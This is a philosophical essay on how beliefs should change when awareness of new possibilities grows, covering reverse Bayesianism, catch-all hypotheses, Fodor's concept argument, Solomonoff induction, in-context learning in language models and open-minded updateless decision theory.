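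Suppose that before the visit the partner gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95, and that a secret visit has a probability of 0.5 given an affair. If the partner thinks a secret visit has a probability of only 0.005 given friendship, the odds after the visit are about five to one in favour of an affair. If thinking of a party raises that probability to 0.05, the odds become about two to one in favour of friendship. This changes the likelihood of the visit given friendship, but not the ratio of the probabilities from before the visit. The rule could therefore still hold for those earlier probabilities, but Karni and Vierø apply it to current ones.

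Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the cinema-goer considers a thriller and a comedy equally likely, then realises that the difficulty of the film's language matters. The cinema-goer knows that the owner has simple tastes, and so is 80 per cent confident that the language is easy. If 70 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

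Defenders of the rule have several replies:

- "An affair" might express a different proposition before and after the person thinks of a party, so there is no common ratio to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and it would leave the rule with little to apply to.
- The cinema-goer might simply be correcting careless reasoning, since the owner's tastes were known all along. They answer that the new distinction supplied a link that the inference needed.
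- Growth might come in two steps, with awareness growing first under the rule and ordinary learning changing the ratios afterwards. They object that nothing happens between the steps that could count as evidence for the second.

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents a harder problem, using two cases with the same starting probabilities. In the first, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest considers each equally likely to be the singer, then thinks of a possible second tenant. In the second case, someone about to see a fair coin tossed believes that tails always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives the natural responses, with an arbitrary probability of 0.2 for the new possibility.

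| Proposition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | none | 0.2 |
| Some tenant is singing | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It lands with the lion up | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| It lands with Stonehenge up | none | 0.2 |
| It lands tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the guest thinks of another tenant, "Bob is singing" and "some tenant is singing" have the same probability. If every ratio has to stay the same, these two must remain equal, so the other tenant has zero probability of singing. An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's paper limited the rule to pairs of propositions for which the growth is evidentially irrelevant. This allows the natural answer for the flat, but for the coin it keeps heads as probable as the lion. The probability of heads then drops below one half, which is absurd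 for a fair coin.

The cases match in every probability the person started with, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both answers. Mahtani concludes that the answers must also depend on the person's earlier attitudes towards the unconsidered possibility. A defender could reply that the description of the coin case omits a relevant belief, that the chance of heads is one half. Including this belief would distinguish the cases, but the defender would still need a principle for deciding which ratios to preserve.

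Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by separating the change in the algebra from the assignment of new probabilities. Roussos argues that, given these cases, we need a theory of the first stage before we can define a rule for the second. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, asks whether the standard arguments for conditioning can yield such a rule.

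Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, under which a person's new probabilities, conditional on what they used to regard as certain, must equal their old ones. After the person discovers dramas, their probabilities given "thriller or comedy" would match the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could violate this rule in cases of expansion. Refinement adds nothing outside the old possibilities, so the rule would fix every old probability in those cases. The cinema owner's tastes show why that is too strict. They conclude that no general principle determines which beliefs should stay the same when awareness grows.

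### A hypothesis for everything else

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists include a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the theories formulated so far". A new theory would then take its probability from the catch-all instead of starting at zero. Gelman and Shalizi's doubt about "none of the above" also applies to this catch-all.

A reasoner who considers only two biases for a coin, a 0.5 or 0.8 probability of heads, can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". The likelihood of the catch-all is a weighted average over every hypothesis it covers. For example, a particular sequence of ten flips with two heads has a probability of 0.0067 for a coin with bias 0.2, about eight in a billion for one with bias 0.9, and 1 for a device built to produce exactly that sequence. The reasoner cannot calculate the average because it requires assigning weights to hypotheses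 that nobody has formulated.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept this and leave the catch-all's numbers unspecified. In their open-minded Bayesianism, the catch-all has an unknown prior τ between 0 and 1 and an unknown likelihood x. If pᵢ is the prior of an explicit hypothesis on the assumption that one of the explicit hypotheses is true, and Lᵢ is its likelihood, its posterior is

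(1 − τ) × pᵢ × Lᵢ ÷ [(1 − τ) × Σⱼ pⱼLⱼ + τ × x]

This has no definite value. But the ratio of two explicit hypotheses' posteriors is pᵢLᵢ ÷ pⱼLⱼ, because the unknown quantities cancel.

In their example, a food inspector tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so it favours carelessness over care by a factor of about three million. But the result is very improbable on either hypothesis, so she wonders whether the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she starts again with equal priors for all three hypotheses, contamination comes out 3,125 times as probable as carelessness,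 although she has not tested another dish.

Between such discoveries, Wenmackers and Romeijn have the inspector reason like an ordinary Bayesian, assuming that one of her explicit hypotheses is true. She mentions the catch-all only when she takes a new hypothesis out of it. Their update rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses, and they leave the decision to look for a new one outside the model. They accept that the inspector therefore never has unconditional probabilities for her hypotheses.

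*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that setting priors after seeing the data also removes the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's forecasts will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. A reasoner could keep adding false hypotheses made to fit the data so far, such as the hypothesis that a device was built to produce exactly the coin flips already seen. The paper restores a version of the guarantee with a forward-looking scheme, in which a new hypothesis gains no advantage from fitting old data.

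Steele and Stefánsson question whether a catch-all makes sense from the reasoner's point of view, since understanding "everything else" would require some grasp of all the possibilities, including those the reasoner cannot describe. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people often know something useful about what they cannot specify. Someone who receives a wrapped book may think only of novels and poetry, but if they know the giver loves experimental literature, they may consider "something else" quite likely. A layperson who hears of two theories of fundamental physics may understand neither any better than "some other theory".

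De Canson treats all awareness growth as refinement. When the recipient thinks of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else again", so expansion is refinement of the catch-all. This removes the formal difference between expansion and refinement, but growth still differs from updating, because conditioning does not split a proposition the person treated as a single possibility. De Canson's examples help more with the catch-all's prior than with its likelihood. Knowing the giver's taste makes "something else" more probable, but gives the recipient little idea of how heavy such a book would be.

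People can also expect to discover things they cannot yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model the choices of someone who assigns some probability to discovering an unknown consequence and assigns that consequence a utility in advance.

### Concepts, attention or dispositions?

All these rules assume there is a fact about which possibilities a person is aware of. On one view, being aware of a possibility requires having the concepts to express it. A physicist in 1850 could not have considered special relativity without first learning a lot. How often people acquire such concepts is disputed, partly because of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses.

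Many of the standard examples need no new concepts. The suspicious partner, for example, already knew what a surprise party was. The decision theorist Richard Bradley, whose account Mahtani criticises, holds that an unconsidered possibility is unavailable to consciousness while the person deliberates. His cases include a bus route in an unfamiliar town, something a person has heard but cannot recall, and a possibility that someone has deliberately set aside. He also holds that people have no attitude towards possibilities they are unaware of.

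Mahtani disagrees, because people have dispositions about things that never cross their minds. Suppose the singer in the shower shouts something that reveals another tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in the small flat would be astonished. If neither had any attitude towards another tenant beforehand, their different reactions seem to have no psychological explanation. Mahtani suggests that both may have had a credence (a degree of belief) all along, or at least some other attitude. True unawareness would then be rarer than the literature assumes. She leaves aside radically new concepts and childhood learning.

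The three views classify the same cases differently.

| Case | Awareness as having the concepts | Awareness as availability to consciousness | Awareness as having dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physicist in 1850 and special relativity | Unaware | Unaware | Left open by Mahtani |
| The suspicious partner and the party | Aware | Unaware | Probably aware |
| A quiz answer that someone knows but cannot recall | Aware | Unaware | Aware |

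The argument from surprise is not conclusive. The close friend might be astonished because another tenant conflicts with what the friend already believed, for example that the flat is small and that Bob would have mentioned a flatmate. The friend could combine these beliefs for the first time on hearing the shout, and so be disposed to form a low credence when the question comes up without having held that credence before.

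### How an observer could tell

Surprise does not separate growing awareness from updating either, because a person who had given another tenant a probability of one in a thousand would also be surprised. Asking the person to bet on the possibility also fails, because the question brings the possibility to mind. The following tests avoid these problems, but each leaves another explanation open.

1. *Do the forecasts fit a single prior?* An updater's forecasts before and after a discovery should all follow from the same prior and the evidence so far. The table compares a food inspector who has not thought of contaminated strips with one who gave them a probability of 1 per cent from the start and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen.

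   | Positive tests so far | Forecast for the next dish: strips not considered (%) | Forecast for the next dish: strips given 1 per cent (%) |
   |---|---|---|
   | 0 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
   | 1 | 19.1 | 26.2 |
   | 2 | 20.0 | 46.8 |
   | 5 | 20.0 | 98.8 |

If the first inspector then thinks of the strips, her forecast jumps from 20 per cent to nearly 100 without another test. Updating on evidence can't explain this jump because she has no new evidence, though a person who had put off a difficult calculation might show a similar one. The observer should also decide in advance which priors to consider, because an odd enough prior can reproduce almost any single series of forecasts.

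2. *Does merely mentioning the possibility change the reasoner's other beliefs?* An ideal updater has already taken every possibility in the algebra into account, so a reminder that carries no evidence should have no effect. If the suspicious partner becomes less suspicious when a stranger mentions surprise parties, that points to growth, at least on the view that awareness is availability to consciousness. If the suggestion comes from a friend who may know about a party, it is evidence, and an updater should respond to it as well.

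3. *Does the reasoner begin to treat differently cases that used to seem the same?* This is a test for refinement. Before thinking about difficulty, the cinema-goer might pay the same to see a French film with slow, simple dialogue as one full of rapid slang. Later they pay more for the simple one, although their French and their taste in films have not changed. The earlier indifference is informative only if difficulty would already have affected their enjoyment.

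4. *Did the reasoner take cheap precautions or look for information?* Mahtani's traveller has never thought about whether a bus goes to the next town. On passing a bus stop, a traveller who gave the idea some weight might stop to read the timetable, whereas one who had never considered it would have no reason to. Walking past is weaker evidence, since a traveller might consider a bus too unlikely to be worth the delay.

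5. *Can the reasoner use the new possibility without being taught anything first?* If a colleague had asked the French doctors whether mosquitoes from the bowls could spread yellow fever, they would have understood the question and known how to investigate it. They already had the concepts and lacked only the connection. A physicist in 1850 would have needed a long explanation before being able to use special relativity to predict anything. Needing such teaching is a sign of growth on the view that awareness requires concepts, but the observer has to check that the lesson supplied new concepts and did not merely add evidence for a theory the physicist could already have stated.

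## Can a wide enough prior account for every case of novelty?

One argument for a closed hypothesis space does not depend on any experiment and is meant to cover every language model at once:

1. A model with fixed weights assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens.
2. When the model responds to a prompt, it conditions that one distribution on the prompt.
3. Conditioning adds no possibilities, so whatever the model learns from the prompt was already among its possibilities.

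The first two steps are hard to dispute. A model's probability for a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, and a transformer's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability. The probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the prompt, which leaves the product of the next-token probabilities for the continuation. This is true of any autoregressive predictor, one that predicts each token from the tokens before it.

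A predictor can assign a positive probability to every text and still learn nothing. For example, a network that always gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability assigns a positive probability to every poem and every proof. It also conditions on its prompt without error, but it still gives each possible next token a probability of 1 in 50,000.

By this argument, even a clear case of awareness growth counts as conditioning. Suppose the reasoner who considers only coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.8 always thinks of the 0.2 coin if ten flips include two heads or fewer, and then recalculates with equal prior weight on all three. After two heads in ten flips, the forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.24. An observer can multiply the reasoner's successive forecasts to get a probability for every sequence of flips. Each forecast, including 0.24, is then a conditional probability of that single distribution,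 even though the reasoner reached 0.24 by adding a hypothesis.

Every predictor can be described as a Bayesian that is completely certain of one hypothesis, its whole distribution over the data. A defender could therefore say that this reasoner was Bayesian all along, but that would not distinguish it from any other predictor. De Finetti's theorem supplies a more informative prior only for forecasters who ignore the order of the data, and this reasoner takes order into account.

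The argument fails because "possibilities" means sequences of tokens in the opening premise but tasks, rules or concepts in the conclusion. The original two-coin reasoner, for example, gives every sequence of flips some probability, but its prior still doesn't include the 0.2 coin.

The premises do limit how many sequences a model can assign high probability. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to one, so at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 flips can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. A model that is well prepared for some prompts must therefore be worse prepared for others. But the same limit applies to a reasoner who adds hypotheses, so it cannot be used to distinguish the selection reading from the growth reading.

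Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry, that their broad definition of in-context learning may seem to make the term vacuous. They reply that a model has learned something if it reads a truly novel definition in a prompt and then uses it to answer questions correctly. Their simplest example is a network trained to store a list of numbers and reproduce it after a delay, which it can do even for lists that never occurred in training. The network could always have produced any such list, but it had no tendency to produce a particular one until the prompt supplied it.

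### A claim about the prior that could be false

The claim that a model's prior mirrors its pretraining data is more informative, because it specifies how much probability each hypothesis has. That has measurable consequences. Let w be a hypothesis's prior probability, μ(x) the probability it gives to the data x, and ξ(x) the average of such probabilities over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is w × μ(x) ÷ ξ(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

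log μ(x) − log ξ(x) = log(1/w) − log(1/posterior)

The left side is the reasoner's total extra loss compared with someone who knew the hypothesis from the start. As the reasoner becomes certain, the last term goes to zero and the extra loss approaches log(1/w). A reasoner who gives the 0.2 coin a prior of 1 in 100 therefore loses about 6.6 extra bits in becoming certain of it.

Suppose a search of the pretraining text indicates that a rule governs at most one document in a billion. A model whose prior matches that text should accumulate about 30 bits more log loss than a predictor that already knows the rule before it becomes certain of the rule. If the model predicts equally well after only 10 bits of excess loss, it behaved as if the rule's prior were about 1 in 1,000, and the claim that its prior matches the text is false. An excess above 30 bits would be less informative, since a network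 with the right prior might update badly.

For this test, researchers must estimate how rare the rule is before they see the model's performance. They must also exclude other hypotheses that make the same predictions, such as copying the label of the most similar example, because the model could be using one of those instead and need fewer examples to do so.

Experiments have refuted the claim for some small networks. For example, the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues did much better on new tasks than a prior restricted to their training tasks allows. A defender can reply that the relevant prior is the wider distribution from which the training data came. Some idealisation of this kind is reasonable, because any body of text is only a sample. But if the defender widens the distribution each time a model succeeds at something unexpected, no result can count against the claim,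 which makes it as empty as the argument from token sequences.

### Fodor's circle

Fodor made a similar argument about human minds, beginning in 1975. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, summarizes the argument this way. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, a person has to consider a hypothesis that involves the concept. Anyone who does so can already think thoughts involving the concept, and therefore already has it. So people cannot acquire concepts by testing hypotheses.

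*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes how Fodor's conclusions varied over the years. In 1975 he argued that learning cannot increase what a mind is able to express, because combining old concepts adds no expressive power, and a learner cannot use any other kind of new concept in a hypothesis without already having it. In 1981 he added that most everyday concepts, including "carburetor", are not combinations of simpler ones and so must be innate. By 2008 he held that nobody can learn even "green or triangular", because the hypothesis a learner would have to test already uses that concept.

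Rule and Piantadosi reject the idea that people never learn concepts, but they accept that inference cannot change a prior's support. They note that the same limit applies to neural networks. A network's architecture determines which functions some setting of its weights could compute, and training only selects among them. In-context learning involves a second, smaller space, which contains the ways one fixed setting of the weights can respond to different prompts. Fodor's argument applies to both spaces, so if it rules out learning from a prompt, it also rules out learning in pretraining.

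### What a typewriter contains

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies to Fodor with the distinction Wu mentions. What Perfors calls the latent space contains all the hypotheses a learner can represent. The explicit space contains only those the learner is currently considering and can compare, test and use to make predictions. Perfors compares the latent space to all the documents that an English typewriter with unlimited paper could produce, which include *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. The explicit space corresponds to the pages someone has typed, which people can read, edit or burn.

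On this account, learning includes both generating hypotheses, which moves them from the latent to the explicit space, and testing them. If having a concept only means being able to represent it, Fodor is right that all concepts are innate, but Perfors calls this "true but trivial". If having a concept means that it is available for use in thought, people can acquire new concepts.

Perfors also argues that no learner could add to its latent space. Any explanation of how a new hypothesis got into that space would have to cite some rule or process, and everything that process could ever add would form a larger latent space, also fixed in advance. For example, the coin reasoner's habit puts the 0.2 coin in the latent space from the beginning, although the coin enters the explicit space only after ten flips. The only exception would be a hypothesis that arrived arbitrarily, by no process at all.

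This is a good argument against defining growth as enlarging the latent space, but it doesn't affect most cases that interest decision theorists. The suspicious partner, for example, could always have represented a surprise party but had not considered one. Since every learner has a latent space of some kind, Perfors recommends asking how large it is and how strongly the learner's prior favours some hypotheses.

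The size of the hypothesis space doesn't determine where a learner gets the information to pick one hypothesis from it. Rule and Piantadosi measure this with word processors that can all produce any English text. They estimate that the text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of it. If the program has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user only has to press them in the right order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. With a single button for the whole book, the user supplies almost nothing, because the text is already in the program.

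They define the degree to which a learner possesses a concept c as

T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept and R(c) is the part the learner has to extract from outside. The three programs have the same latent space but possess the book to very different degrees.

The random word grids that Park and colleagues gave to Llama-3.1-8B are like the program with chapter buttons. Even if the model had learned all about grids in pretraining, the prompt had to supply about 41 bits to single out one arrangement of the 16 words. A wide prior can explain why the model could use those bits, but they came from the prompt.

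R(c) can also exceed T(c) when a learner's existing ideas make a new one harder to learn. Rule and Piantadosi suggest relativity as a possible case for people, who tend to think of space and time in Newtonian terms. Flipped labels may be a case for language models. The rule "give the opposite label" takes few bits to state, but models needed many examples to follow it confidently.

### A prior over every program

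The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a far wider prior in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains it through probability measures, which assign consistent probabilities to all sequences of zeros and ones. A measure is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities. There are infinitely many such measures, but they can form a numbered list μ₁, μ₂, and so on, because every program is a finite string of symbols. The prior gives each measure a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most one, and predicts with the mixture

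ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) × μᵢ(x)

The list includes the 0.2 coin, a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, and a source that prints the binary digits of π. It also includes the forecasts of the reasoner who adds the 0.2 coin after ten flips, since a program could follow the same procedure.

ξ(x) is a sum of positive terms, so it is never smaller than any one of them, w(i) × μᵢ(x). On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss is therefore at most log(1/w(i)) greater than that of the i-th predictor on the list. Whatever a reasoner gains by adding hypotheses, as long as a program could imitate the process, the universal mixture falls behind by no more than a constant.

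*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment. The argument relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that computer programs can carry out any well-defined mechanical procedure. Sterkenburg is more cautious, because the claim that nature produces only computable patterns is itself an assumption that is hard to evaluate.

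No machine can run the universal mixture, which is a bigger problem for the closed-space argument. Sterkenburg presents a simple proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a program can compute, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor handles badly. At each step, this second program runs the predictor, finds an outcome to which it gives a probability of one half or less, and makes that outcome the next item. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while someone who knew the pattern would lose nothing.

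If the forecaster treats every bias as equally likely, the construction can produce a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The first forecast is 1/2, so either outcome will do. If the first item is heads, the forecast for heads rises to 2/3, so the next item is tails. This returns the forecast to 1/2, and the next item can be heads again.

A transformer is also a computable predictor, so for any fixed weights there is a computable pattern of zeros and ones that the model would never learn, even with an unlimited context window. The universal mixture learns every such pattern, so it cannot be computable. A later version of the theory, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous, requires only values that a program can approach from below, even if it cannot determine how close it is. According to Sterkenburg, a more general form of Putnam's argument also defeats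 this version.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation to Solomonoff's prior has the same long-run behaviour. Without such an approximation, the prior is useless as a guide for real learners. It also depends on the programming language used to describe the hypotheses. Solomonoff's prior is therefore a poor model of what a language model contains. It does show that a prior can in principle account for any computable form of growth, but only for a reasoner with unlimited computation.

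### Hypotheses written out during reasoning

Rule and Piantadosi argue that limited computation also makes it possible to gain expressive power. They think human minds can in principle carry out any computation, so a person with unlimited memory and time would have no expressive power left to gain. But a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot express an idea that needs six. If it first builds two groups of three symbols and names each group, it can express the idea by combining the two names. They call this chunking, and point to computer models of Bayesian learning that use it.

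Written reasoning may do something similar for a language model. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one. If it writes down an intermediate result, later tokens can start from that result. The model can also check a written hypothesis against the examples, compare it with a rival or revise it, which are uses Perfors associates with the explicit space. Perfors, like Rule and Piantadosi, is writing about people, so applying their ideas to language models is an extrapolation.

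An ideal Bayesian with unlimited computation would not benefit from text it writes for itself, because that text contains no new evidence about the task. But GPT-5.1 solved more CL-bench tasks when it first listed the rules its answer had to follow, and the gain depended on the content of the list, not just on the extra text.

Deigan's reply to Fodor is relevant to language models because they usually choose their words partly at random. Deigan questions whether someone who considers a hypothesis must have the ability to think it. A person can draw ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000 by chance without having the ability to draw that particular ball. Bayesian models of human thought often generate hypotheses by random sampling. If people do the same, a person could hit on a hypothesis by luck, find that it fits the evidence and only then become able to call the concept to mind at will.

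Similarly, suppose a model writes the correct rule in only one of a thousand attempts. The rule is in its latent space, but the model cannot reliably produce it. Once an attempt contains the rule, the model may be able to recognise that it fits the examples and apply it. It seems reasonable to describe this as moving a hypothesis from the latent to the explicit space, although the effect lasts only while the text remains in the prompt.

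However, a model can copy a technical definition from a document without being able to apply it, and it can write down a rule that doesn't influence its answer. An experimenter could test whether the model uses a written rule by replacing it with a different one and seeing whether the answers to new cases change to match. A model also doesn't always need to write a hypothesis down. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on a grid and a ring, Llama's activations showed both structures at once, without the model putting either into words.

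### Choosing a policy before seeing any context

The difference between latent and explicit hypotheses matters in practice for an agent that commits in advance. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a whole policy, a rule for every possible situation, by its expected value under the prior, and then follows it without re-evaluating it on later evidence. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays on tails, even though it then has nothing to gain.

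Like the training of a network, this choice weights an unlikely situation by its probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" by driving on. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash.

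A normal opponent swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens, and dares if her policy is to swerve in response. A "crazy" opponent always dares. If p is the prior probability that the opponent is crazy, Alice has two main options:

| Alice's policy | Expected utility | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −10p | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

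She should always dare if p is below 0.1 and be ready to swerve if it is above. If p is 0.05, she may be surprised to see the opponent dare, but she accounted for that case when she chose her policy, and under UDT she should keep to it.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of a crazy opponent. Always daring seems to guarantee her the best outcome, because every opponent she can imagine would swerve. Then the opponent dares, and she realizes that he might be crazy. Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it ignores such discoveries and keeps to its plan. A closed-minded Alice would keep daring, and would crash if the opponent really is crazy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have considered the two types equally likely, always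 daring has an expected utility of −5, so she swerves.

Alice could presumably have represented a crazy driver all along, but this didn't help her choose, because a possibility she had not considered could not count against always daring. A choice made in advance depends on the explicit space at that moment. Conditioning the original prior cannot correct the mistake either. A developer of the open-minded approach, commenting on the forum post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, describes becoming aware of new possibilities as changing the prior's support.

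Open-mindedness can be exploited. A normal opponent who knows that Alice would reconsider can dare on purpose, which makes her think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent cannot both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be immune to such exploitation. They give priority to the best policy. In a reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*, they add that revising a commitment loses no expected value under the prior the agent now thinks it should have had.

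A very wide prior, such as Solomonoff's, would include crazy drivers from the outset, but *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that it creates a different problem. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance to a world of lizards who richly reward any agent whose policy is to update on evidence in the ordinary way. Under UDT, the agent then refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth for the sake of rewards in the lizard world. Evidence that it is on Earth does not change this, because it still judges policies by the original prior. An ordinary Bayesian would lose interest in the lizards as that evidence came in, but an updateless agent with a wide prior can go on favouring worlds that do not exist, whatever it learns.

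One commenter objects that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem. An agent might never eat apples because its prior gives a high probability to a god who rewards abstaining from them after death, and no evidence from this life would settle whether that god exists. The commenter thinks a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, which might also solve the lizard problem. The post's author replies that UDT faces both problems, and that the lizard problem is harder to solve.

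The post also argues that a prior can account for every set of beliefs the agent might later adopt only if it is large enough to contain them all. Those beliefs may be as complex as the prior or more so, particularly if the agent gains computing power or learns from others. A bounded agent may therefore have to commit to a prior before it can describe some of the hypotheses it will later need.
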